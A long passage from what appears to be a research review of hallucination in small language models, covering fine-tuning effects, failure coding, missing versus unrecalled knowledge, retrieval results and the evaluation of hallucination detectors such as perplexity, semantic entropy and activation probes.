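The strongest evidence that training can teach a model to sound like a field without teaching it the facts comes from Porwal and colleagues. They trained on 1,260 question-answer pairs, far less text than Doll and colleagues used, and adjusted only about 1% of the model's parameters. The model answered 82% of the test questions correctly, which is partly explained by how closely they resembled the training questions. To see what the model had learned, they chose 39 function and parameter names from the library, 23 of which reveal their purpose, as "cancel_job" does, and 16 of which don't.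 They tested the names in stages, and only those that passed one stage went on to the next.

| Stage | Passed, obvious names (23) | Passed, other names (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 20 | 3 |
| Name the function that does a given task | 9 | 0 |
| Pick it from a list of similar names | 1 | 0 |
| Recognise what it shares with a known tool | 0 | 0 |

The model evidently inferred what functions do from their names. It would answer a question about "cancel_job" correctly and fluently, but would probably give an equally fluent wrong answer about a function with a less helpful name. The same thing happened with a question about file types, where the model answered that Lamini can process audio and video although, according to the reference, video would need other software.

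Its answers averaged more specialist terms than the references (2.4 against 1.6), but they were also longer (86 words against 48). Per 100 words, they used fewer terms than the references, 2.7 against 3.3. Porwal and colleagues didn't count terms separately for wrong answers or for answers from before the training, so these figures can't show that training made errors sound more expert.

A 7-billion-parameter model appears to learn some facts from billions of words of medical text, but mostly style from about a thousand question-answer pairs. We don't yet know whether the errors that remain become more convincing, but this would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could collect the questions that a model gets wrong both before and after domain training, show readers the two wrong answers without the reference answer, and ask which one they would believe.

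### Coding failures by hand

A hospital or law firm can't learn from published percentages how its own model fails on its own questions, so people have to read the model's answers. They should draw a random sample from all the answers, not just those marked wrong, because automatic graders accept correct answers that also contain false claims. A sample that includes 150 failures has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a given type that makes up 2% of failures. Estimates of how common each type is will be less precise, since a type found in 20% of 150 failures has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

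The next step is to write a codebook, a list of types with definitions and rules for difficult cases. For *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a test with images, four team members first wrote free comments on 150 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers. A language model grouped the comments, and the team revised the groups into five types. Starting from comments keeps people from forcing answers into categories made for another field. The codebook should then define where one type ends and another begins. For instance, a reply that names one of two genes is an omission, and a reply that names no gene is generic. A reply that names one right gene and one wrong one also needs a rule.

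Definitions of error categories should describe the answer, not its presumed cause. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) has one category for gaps in a model's specialist knowledge and another for factual inaccuracies. If a model names the wrong gene, nobody can tell from the answer alone which category applies.

The codebook also needs a label for faulty questions. In *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean test, 342 of 5,808 wrong answers (6%) were due to wrong answer keys, ambiguous options and similar defects. Annotators find such faults more easily if they answer the question themselves before looking at the key. A member of Wu and Xiao's team did this for 27 questions, mostly ones on which two models had disagreed, and later classified 14 as invalid or unsupported by the source.

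At least two people should label the same answers independently, without knowing which model wrote them. Technical claims are slow to label. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed about ten hours for some 120 claims from ten replies. They agreed on whether a source existed for 93.5% of the claims, and on whether it supported the text for 92.5%.

Researchers should report agreement for each type of failure, giving both the raw percentage and kappa. For example, two people might check 150 answers for generic replies. Both label 20 answers generic and 115 not generic, while the first person alone labels 8 generic and the second alone labels 7. They agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa is only 0.67, and they agree on only 20 of the 35 answers that at least one of them labeled generic. They should discuss the 15 disagreements, rewrite the rule and test it on new answers.

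An answer can also fail in several ways at once. *LLMEval-Fair* and *KLEAR* record one main label per answer, so the shares add up to 100%, while *BEAR-Bench* allows several. With one label, the result can depend on which failure takes priority. *LLMEval-Fair* ranks gaps in knowledge first and bad formatting last. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) first uses a program to check for incoherent text and loops, in which a three-word phrase repeats five or more times, and then has a judge look for factual errors. A looping reply with a false claim would count as a knowledge problem in the first study and a repetition problem in the second. If Doll and colleagues had used a single label and put language mixing first, at most nine of Mistral 7B's 216 replies after training could have counted as hallucinations.

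Combining the two approaches works well for short factual questions. Each reply gets exactly one label for its core, such as correct, wrong item, generic answer or abstention, and any number of marks for other faults, such as a false addition, a repeated phrase or a change of language. The percentages for the core labels add up to 100%, so they can be used to calculate the usual scores. The marks record other errors, such as a made-up discovery date in a reply that names the right genes.

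## Missing knowledge or failed recall

When a model answers a question wrongly, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or failed to recall it. For example, a model might name the wrong band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, even if its parameters hold the answer, Oasis. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls missing facts "empty shelves" and unrecalled ones "lost keys". Kim and colleagues call an error a "semantic illusion" if the same model, without further training, can correctly answer an equivalent question.

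If a model lacks a fact, the fact has to come from more training, a larger model or a supplied document. If the model already holds the fact but fails to recall it, a better prompt or a different kind of fine-tuning may be enough.

### Limited room and rare facts

The simplest argument for missing knowledge is that a small model can store little information. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the training data were random, so a model could reproduce them only by memorising them. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Earlier experiments with made-up biographies, summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), gave about 2 bits per parameter. At these rates, a 4-billion-parameter model can hold between 1 and 1.8 gigabytes of information. *How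 Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that such experiments stopped training too early to reach the maximum, so the limit may be higher.

Even at the lower figure, a model has more than enough capacity to store the answers to any one test. Specifying a birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, which is roughly four parameters' worth. But facts compete for space with grammar, computer code and everything else in a far larger body of training text, and nothing in training indicates which facts a later test will cover. Facts that rarely appear in the text are the most likely to be missing, because training reinforces them least.

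### Errors that follow from the training data

Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors would remain even if a model had unlimited room, because the training data don't contain every fact. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern lets a model work out one answer from the others. It makes these assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independent of the answers to other questions.
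- The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with its correct answer or with "I don't know". They contain no errors.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Users ask each question as often, relative to the others, as it comes up in training.

The important quantity is the singleton rate s, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. Suppose six of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different obscure person's. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

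The two one-off birthdays indicate how many others are missing, even though a model may well memorise those two. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of one-off observations in a sample is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the examples are one-offs, about 20% of future questions should concern people whose birthdays never appeared in training. A random date for one of these people is almost always wrong.

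The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For all answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, taken together, δ is the difference between how often they occur in the training data and how often the model produces them.

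With s = 20%, perfect calibration (δ = 0) and 100 million training examples, the error rate must be at least 18.0%. With 1 million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. With 10,000, the subtracted term containing N exceeds 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of at most about s + 13/√N.

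The minimum error rate depends on calibration. A program that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it gives that reply far more often than it appears in the training data, so δ is large and the theorem no longer gives a minimum. Next-word training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its data better by rescaling its probabilities. The theorem therefore describes base models. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, and most small models in use have also had some further training. Whether that training reduces hallucination depends partly on incentives, since accuracy scores reward guessing.

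The minimum is the same for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with a trillion, so it can't explain why small models do worse. Kalai and colleagues address this with a separate result about models too limited to represent the right answers. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it gets at least half of such cases wrong. Real facts also tend to be less arbitrary than birthdays, so a model has a better chance of guessing them correctly than the theorem assumes.

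### How much models of each size hold

Calderon and colleagues measured missing and unrecalled facts separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, including four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. The model had to continue the text or answer a question placed at the end. They counted the fact as encoded if most of the model's gradable replies to either task were right.

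To meet a stricter standard for knowing a fact, the model had to answer each of four questions correctly most of the time without the article. Two questions followed the article's order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (who played their first gig there?).

The 1-billion-parameter Gemma had failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. As the models grew, more of their failures involved facts they had encoded but couldn't recall. Such facts peaked at 40% of all facts, or 33% when the models could reason first. The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. On this evidence, missing knowledge is the main problem for the smallest models, and failed recall becomes the larger problem as models grow.

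Both figures depend on the definitions. A very small model may fail to follow a 100-word passage and so not complete a fact it has encoded, in which case 85% would be too high. The count of recall failures includes cases where a model answers in one direction but not the other. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when answer options were given, so the models could recognise answers they had failed to produce. Wording mattered much less than direction. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that copied the article's phrasing and more natural ones.

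Reasoning helped models trained for it recover 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but at most 20% of the missed facts that weren't encoded. This may help explain why reasoning didn't make the small Qwen3 models more accurate in the Minecraft test, since most of the facts they missed may not have been encoded.

Large models can also fail to use facts they can recall. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, and asked about the deciding facts separately. In 61% of the cases where one Claude model chose wrongly, it had answered both separate questions correctly.

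### Looking for the answer inside the model

Researchers can also look for traces of the right answer in a model's internal calculations. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for them in eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated the test on five Qwen3 base models of 0.6 to 14 billion. Each model answered 500 PopQA questions after seeing three worked examples. The eight main models answered 14 to 28% correctly.

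A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Each token t also has a list of numbers, w(t). After the last layer, the model multiplies the matching entries of h and w(t) and adds up the results to get the token's raw score, z(t) = h · w(t). Ruscio and Thompson studied only the first token of each answer. They counted a failure when the correct first token didn't have the highest score, ignoring tokens such as punctuation.

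For each failure, they tried to decode the correct token from the hidden states between 40% and 90% of the way through the layers. The simplest method applies the model's final scoring step to these earlier states. A failure counted as readable if the correct token scored higher than up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other PopQA questions of the same kind. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys were other people's birthplaces, so a token couldn't pass merely because it looked like a city name.

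They also trained a probe, a small program, to pick the correct token out of the decoys, and a control probe with randomly assigned answers. The last two columns show what happened when they raised the correct token's score.

| Model | Failures out of 500 | Readable, simple method | Readable, trained probe | Control probe | First token fixed | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 423 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 13.9% | 82.7% | 30.5% |
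| Llama 3.2 3B | 383 | 41.8% | 27.2% | 13.3% | 82.8% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 399 | 37.3% | 27.8% | 11.8% | 92.5% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 409 | 23.2% | 30.8% | 11.2% | 90.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 426 | 25.6% | 30.3% | 10.6% | 89.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 403 | 25.8% | 29.3% | 14.9% | 89.8% | 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 369 | 38.5% | 30.6% | 10.0% | 87.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 358 | 36.0% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 84.6% | 38.0% |

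A third method, which corrects for differences between layers, classified 33 to 43% of failures as readable. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16% of failures.

Some readable failures are due to chance, since a random choice among nine tokens is right 11% of the time, close to the control probe's results. The trained probe's lead over the control, 14 to 21 percentage points, is a better guide to how often the hidden states held information about the answer. Even that information may be slight, because the correct birthplace can rank above the eight decoys but below dozens of places the test didn't include.

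### Raising the right answer's score

Whether the model picks the correct token depends on the margin between its final score and that of its strongest rival:

M = z(correct) − z(rival)

If the correct token scores 12 and the rival scores 13, the margin is −1. The model then gives the rival about 2.7 (e¹) times the probability of the correct token.

Ruscio and Thompson tested whether a higher score for the correct token would fix the failures. Let u be w(correct) scaled to a length of 1. The support for the correct token is h · u, and T is the median support among the answers that the model got right. They replaced the final hidden state with

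h′ = h + (T − h · u)u

which raises or lowers the support to exactly T. This made the model choose the correct first token in 83 to 93% of failures. A random change of the same size fixed at most 0.6%, and setting the rival's support to its typical level in successful answers fixed no more than 8%. The edit was less effective in small Qwen3 models, where it fixed 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion.

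The researchers had to know the correct token to make this edit, which would raise that token's score whether or not the model had learned the fact. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models already held most of the answers. Ruscio and Thompson also paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin, and the readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points. They treat these comparisons as provisional because their code could mix up repeated questions. In the Qwen3 runs, which avoided that problem, readable failures also recovered less often, but the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five models.

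After the edit, only 31 to 38% of the former failures ended in a correct complete answer. Many names start with the same token, so a correct first token can still lead to the wrong person or place. It can also serve as a hint, so some of the corrected answers may be guesses.

A bias towards common words seems to explain few of these errors, since removing the part of the hidden state associated with word frequency fixed only 2 to 5% of failures. Frequent tokens did tend to have higher average scores, and the average final state favoured the wrong token over the correct one in 67 to 82% of failures.

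An earlier version of the study mistakenly applied a scaling step called normalisation to the final hidden state twice. Scores recalculated from that state agreed with the model's own top choice as little as 16% of the time, compared with at least 96% after the correction. Qwen2.5 3B was the worst case. The earlier version concluded that raising the answer's support almost never worked in that model, but the corrected version reports that it fixed 91% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson also changed the prompts, so the correction may not account for the whole difference. They withdrew their division of models into two types.

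### When only the prompt format changes

The clearest cases of failed recall came from changing the prompt's format while keeping the question the same. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson searched 500 questions for cases where one of four formats produced the correct answer and another produced a wrong first token. They found 18 to 45 cases per model.

Copying the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers, corrected the first token in 56 to 89% of cases. A hidden state copied from a different question corrected at most 12%. The earlier layers had evidently assembled information about that fact in one prompt format but not the other.

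These models could produce the answers, so the facts weren't missing. But such cases made up only 4 to 9% of the questions. Trying a few formats would correct some of a small model's errors, but not most of them.

### Supplying the fact

If a model lacks a fact, giving it a passage that states the fact should help. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested this with 4-bit versions of instruction-tuned models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model first answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA without context. Pandey labelled a question "known" if the model's answer exactly matched a reference answer and "unknown" otherwise. The models then answered 756 of the questions again with a passage containing the reference answer.

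| | SmolLM2 360M | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions "known" without context | 1.3% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| "Unknown" questions answered correctly with the passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| "Known" questions still answered correctly with the passage | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

The largest model answered only 14.6% of its unknown questions with the passage in front of it, and it lost 41.6% of the answers it had previously got right. Overall, the passages raised its accuracy by about 4 points. (SmolLM2's result for known questions rests on just 11 questions.)

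Pandey's program sorted the 2,588 failures with a passage into six categories. The largest was irrelevant text, or replies with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which accounted for all of SmolLM2's failures and 61 to 73% of those in the Qwen models. For example, Qwen2.5 3B called the Jutland Peninsula a large body of water when asked which country it is in. Refusals made up 20% of failures at 1.5 billion parameters, 7% at 3 billion and 24% at 7 billion. Other replies named the wrong thing from the passage, such as Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*. Correct answers inside longer sentences made up 7 to 8% of the failures. Counting them as correct would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's result on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

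The passages are a more serious problem than the wording. Pandey chose them by searching for the text of the reference answer in a collection that covered about 2% of English Wikipedia. This search found a match for 76% of the questions, which is suspiciously high. An ordinary search for passages about the question found one containing the answer in its top 20 results for only 23%. Many of the supposedly correct passages may therefore have mentioned "Denmark" or "1889" in connection with something else. A model would then be right to reply that the context doesn't contain the answer. Pandey acknowledges that some mentions may be incidental, and found that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of the passages changed the results by no more than a point. That check would not help much if most of the passages were unsuitable.

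The results for known questions are more informative because the models had just answered these correctly without context. The facts were not missing, yet adding a passage often changed their answers. The prompt told the models to answer from the context, which may have discouraged them from using what they had memorised. In a separate test of Qwen2.5 3B with 200 questions and ordinary search results, allowing the model to ignore the context raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 12.5%. Accuracy was 19.5% with no passages.

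### First-aid questions with and without a manual

In *Pocket RAG*, a study of first-aid advice on phones without an internet connection, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that even smaller models benefited from passages. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on physical first aid and 200 on psychological first aid, all based on World Health Organization training materials. Three models answered the questions from memory, then with passages from such materials that the software had sorted by relevance.

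| Model | Physical, no passages | Physical, with passages | Psychological, no passages | Psychological, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80.5% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 77.5% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 1B | 31.0% | 62.5% | 31.0% | 57.0% |

Better search raised Qwen's score on physical first aid to 94.5%.

The difference from Pandey's results probably comes more from the tests than the models. In this test, the passages came from the kind of material the questions were based on, so they were much more likely to state the answer. The models also only had to choose one of four options, which removes the problem of matching free-text answers.

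Answer options can also inflate scores obtained without passages, as they did on the medical exams, so Qwen's 80.5% doesn't mean it could state four fifths of the procedures unaided. Llama's 31% is close to the 25% expected from random guessing, and may reflect missing knowledge or trouble with the format. Retrieval doubled Llama's score, but the model still missed more than a third of the physical first-aid questions, either because the search failed to find the right passages or because Llama couldn't use them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice doesn't capture the open-ended questions of a real emergency.

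### Separating memory from reasoning and instructions

Some wrong answers have little to do with memory. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 9,448 items that divides errors into four types, two of which involve memory. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter model with a much larger one.

| Error type | What the items test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
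|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | Common misconceptions, people who share a name | 25.5% | 19.8% |
| Missing knowledge | Invented things, recent news, private information, specialist facts | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning error | Mathematics, logic, summaries | 54.5% | 29.5% |
| Instruction error | Word limits, formats, required languages | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Wu and colleagues call these figures hallucination rates, but each is 100% minus the score on that group of items, so even exceeding a word limit raises the rate.

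The smaller model's biggest disadvantage is in reasoning, but this doesn't mean that it has nearly as much knowledge as the larger one. Many of the missing-knowledge items ask about things no model could know, such as invented phones, and test whether the model recognises this. A low hallucination rate on these items is a sign that the model abstains when it should, not that it knows a lot.

The labels also describe the items, not the model's mistakes. A language model assigned each item to a type by reading the question and reference answer, and experts reviewed the result. Nobody checked whether each tested model had learned the fact. For instance, school-level science questions count as "missing knowledge", although a model may well have learned the answer and failed to recall it. *PRISM* can show that a model does badly on a type of task, but not why it missed a particular question.

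In one experiment relevant to recall, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Its mathematics error rate fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, while its knowledge error rate rose from 43.2% to 67.0%. Training on mathematics problems is unlikely to overwrite so many unrelated facts, so much of the increase may come from a change in how the model answers. Testing the trained model with Calderon and colleagues' article passages could settle this, because if it still completed the facts correctly, it would not have lost them.

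### What would count as knowing

Researchers who disagree about whether a model knows a fact may be using different tests. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one completion task, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that answers in one direction but not the other therefore encodes the fact without meeting their criterion for knowledge. A user who asks only in the direction that works would say the model knows the fact.

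| Test | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in another format | The model can produce the answer, unless it guessed | An untried format might work |
| Supply the source text up to the answer | The model holds the fact, or enough to infer it | The model may have misread the text |
| Decode the hidden state | The state favours the answer over the decoys | The decoder may miss information stored in another form |
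| Raise the answer's score | A higher score is enough to change the first token | The rival may have stayed ahead |
| Offer answer options | The model can recognise the answer or eliminate the others | The format may have confused it |
| Supply a passage stating the fact | The model can use the passage | The model may hold the fact but read poorly |

No failure in the table proves that a fact is absent from the model. The evidence is stronger when several different tests fail, and stronger still when the training text is public and doesn't contain the fact. Success is more conclusive evidence that the fact is present, if the researcher allows for guessing. One correct birthday in ten attempts is far more than chance would produce, but one correct answer in ten attempts at a yes/no question is no evidence that the model contains the fact.

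The most useful checks for a specialist test don't require access to hidden states. A researcher can take 100 questions that the model missed and ask each one again in several formats, then with a passage that states the answer, as confirmed by a person. If the model gets a question right in another format, the original error was probably failed recall. If it succeeds only with the passage, the fact is probably missing or very hard to reach, and retrieval is worth trying. If it fails even with the passage, adding documents won't be enough.

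## Detecting wrong answers when no reference is available

When someone uses a small model in practice, there is usually no reference answer to check its reply against. A hallucination detector relies on other evidence, such as the probabilities of the answer's tokens or the model's other replies to the same question. But researchers still need reference answers to build and test the detector. They give a model questions from a set such as TriviaQA, grade the answers, and check whether the detector scores the wrong ones higher. People then use the detector on ungraded questions and assume it works equally well there.

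### AUROC and the choice of threshold

Most studies measure detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *The Illusion of Progress* also used for similarity scores. AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one wrong and one correct answer, in which the wrong answer gets the higher suspicion score. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

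Anyone who uses the detector must choose a threshold above which to withhold an answer. A threshold of 0.65 withholds two of the three wrong answers and no correct ones. A threshold of 0.3 withholds all three wrong answers but also one of the two correct ones. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well any particular one works. If all five scores were half as large, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a threshold of 0.65 would withhold nothing.

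AUROC also doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a detector withholds 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, users see 720 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. If it gets only 100 right, they see 80 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so 69% of the answers they see are wrong.

F1 reflects the choice of threshold, but it can make a useless detector look good. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.50 on Natural Questions, no better than chance, and an F1 of 84%. The F1 was probably high because most of the answers were wrong. If 72% of answers are wrong, flagging every one gives an F1 of 84%. On another question set, the paper's best detector had an AUROC of 0.85 but an F1 of only 32%.

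### Token probability and stated confidence

The cheapest detectors use the probabilities that the model computes anyway. Multiplying them penalises long answers, so researchers often use perplexity, which averages over the n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its perplexity is 1/√0.36, or 1.67. A higher value means that the model assigned lower probabilities, on average, to the tokens in its answer.

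On TriviaQA, Yao and colleagues found that perplexity detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74 for Gemma 2 2B but only 0.52 to 0.55 for Llama 2 7B Chat and two Qwen3 models with 14 and 30 billion parameters. Gemma was a base model and the others had been trained further, which can make token probabilities less reliable. Perplexity also weights every token equally, so in "The Swahili term is *kitenzi*", the predictable opening words can mask a low probability for *kitenzi*, the only word that answers the question.

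Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" or "False". This worked better for the larger models in the same tests, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 for the Qwen3 models but 0.65 for Llama and 0.70 for Gemma. A model can also be prompted for a numerical confidence, but the values Wei and colleagues collected were consistently too high.

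### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that barely knows a fact may give a different answer each time, so disagreement is a warning sign. Counting different wordings would exaggerate it, since "Ukanusho" and "The term is *ukanusho*" are the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. A second model checks whether each answer implies the other, and puts them in the same group if both do. The simplest version then uses the share p(c) of answers in each group c:

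semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose a model answers the Swahili question five times, giving *ukanusho* three times in different wording, *kitenzi* once and *nomino* ("noun") once. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.95. Five answers with different meanings would give ln 5, or 1.61, and five with the same meaning would give 0. The entropy is also 0 if all five answers are *kitenzi*, or if all five say that Swahili has its own grammatical vocabulary, so agreement can't be used to detect a generic answer.

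Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025), in *HalluCounter*, trained a classifier on similar comparisons between a model's answers, and between each answer and the question. They tested it on quiz, science and mathematics questions answered by models with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 for Mistral 7B on one collection of questions to 0.89 for Llama 3 8B on another, and using ten answers instead of three changed it by no more than 0.02. They also report average confidence above 90%, but this is the share of a question's answers that receive the majority verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

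### Asking again with an extra option

Aravindan and Kejriwal designed their "I don't know" experiment to test a detector for multiple-choice questions. If R₁ is the model's first choice and R₂ is its choice after the extra option appears, then

final answer = R₁ if R₁ = R₂, otherwise "I don't know"

The method treats any change as a sign of uncertainty, so it works even though small models almost never choose "I don't know". It needs only two queries and no training.

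Across the four models and four tests, the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 20.1%, but the method also discarded correct answers to about 9% of the questions. Aravindan and Kejriwal add these losses to the wrong answers to get "composite risk", which fell from 40.3% to 29.4%. Asking the model to check its own answer lowered composite risk to 32.6%. Withholding answers with unusually high token entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible tokens, lowered it to 36.6%.

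The entropy method withheld only about 13% of answers, compared with 29% for Second Guess, so the comparison partly reflects the choice of threshold. Second Guess withheld 2.2 wrong answers for each correct one, and the entropy method withheld 1.8, which is a smaller advantage for Second Guess than in composite risk. After the researchers trained two of the models further for multiple-choice questions, Second Guess still reduced composite risk by about 8 points, while the entropy method reduced it by 2.5 at most.

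The benefit was greatest where the model was least accurate. Composite risk fell by more than 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B on a test where it had 32% accuracy. It didn't fall for Qwen3 4B on a test where that model had about 85% accuracy, which left few errors to catch. Each result is based on 100 questions, and the comparison didn't include the simpler method of reordering the original options, which might expose the same uncertainty.

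### Whether correct answers cluster together

Agreement methods depend on the assumption that correct answers resemble one another more than wrong ones do. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, using ten open-weight base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. They wrote 100 questions about recurring events, such as who won the Australian Open, and asked each question about both 2020 and 2022, which made 200 prompts. Each model answered every prompt 150 times at a temperature of 1, producing 300,000 answers in total.

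Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers without seeing a reference, and its labels matched human labels on 87.9% of 1,000 answers. Its instructions were to count any false claim as a hallucination. Because the prompt asked for long, detailed answers, an answer could name the right winner but give a wrong score, and it should then count as wrong. Replies that didn't answer the question also counted as hallucinations, which would include many generic answers. Some questions had false premises, since neither Wimbledon nor the Eurovision Song Contest took place in 2020.

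Ricco and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding of 384 numbers. Correct answers tended to lie closer together than wrong ones. In 87.6% of cases, the difference between the two sets of distances was larger than the average difference after randomly shuffling the labels. But the groups overlapped heavily, since the distance between a correct and a wrong answer was on average only 1.13 times the distance between two answers of the same kind.

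They then used labelled answers to find the direction v that best separates the groups:

v ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹(μ_correct − μ_wrong)

Here each μ is a group's average embedding, S measures the spread within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ = 1.2 keeps the calculation stable. Along this direction, the ratio of distances rose from 1.13 to 7.26. That increase probably overstates how well the method works, because with 384 numbers per answer and at most 150 answers, some direction will separate the answers under almost any set of labels, even random ones.

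Classifying new answers to the same prompt is a better test of the method. Given labels for two thirds of the answers, it classified the remaining third with an average accuracy of 87.2% and an F1 of 90.7%. Most of the improvement came from the first 30 to 50 labels.

| Model | Share of answers wrong | Method's accuracy | Method's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 84.8% | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.6% | 86.8% | 92.1% |
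| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.4% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 86.9% | 92.5% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.9% | 86.1% | 91.5% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 73.4% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 66.4% | 85.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.3% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 78.5% | 85.5% | 89.1% |

The method's F1 is below 90% for four of the ten models, although Ricco and colleagues conclude that it exceeds 90% for all of them. A rule that calls every answer wrong would have an average F1 of about 89%, so the method's 90.7% is a small gain. The rule's accuracy equals the share of wrong answers. Compared with that, the method's accuracy is 19 points higher for Phi-4 but slightly lower for Mistral.

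Ricco and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least five of a model's 150 answers were correct and at least five were wrong, which removed 22.3% of cases. They conclude that hallucinations come mainly from failing to retrieve knowledge that the model has. But the filter removed the questions where the model was most likely to lack the knowledge, and five correct answers in 150 could be lucky guesses when a question has only a few plausible answers.

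The method also needs 30 to 50 labels for each combination of question and model, from someone who already knows the answer. It could reduce the work of labelling a large collection of answers, but it can't check the answer to a new question.

### Classifiers that read activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, including the hidden states in each layer. Ruscio and Thompson could sometimes decode from activations a correct answer that the model hadn't selected, so a classifier might also use activations to detect that the selected answer is wrong. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on activations from answers labelled correct or wrong.

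Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, built a probe that takes the activations from every layer at the end of an answer, compresses each layer's activations to 128 numbers, and learns how much weight to give each layer. They tested it on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, without giving the models any passages.

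The cross-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model, which was at most 0.025 above a simple probe of the last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a score based on token probabilities (0.70) beat both probes. Even so, a modest detector can be useful. Llama 7B got 57% of TriviaQA questions right. When the cross-layer probe was used to withhold 36% of the model's answers, 76% of the rest were right, but the withheld answers included correct ones to 9% of all the questions.

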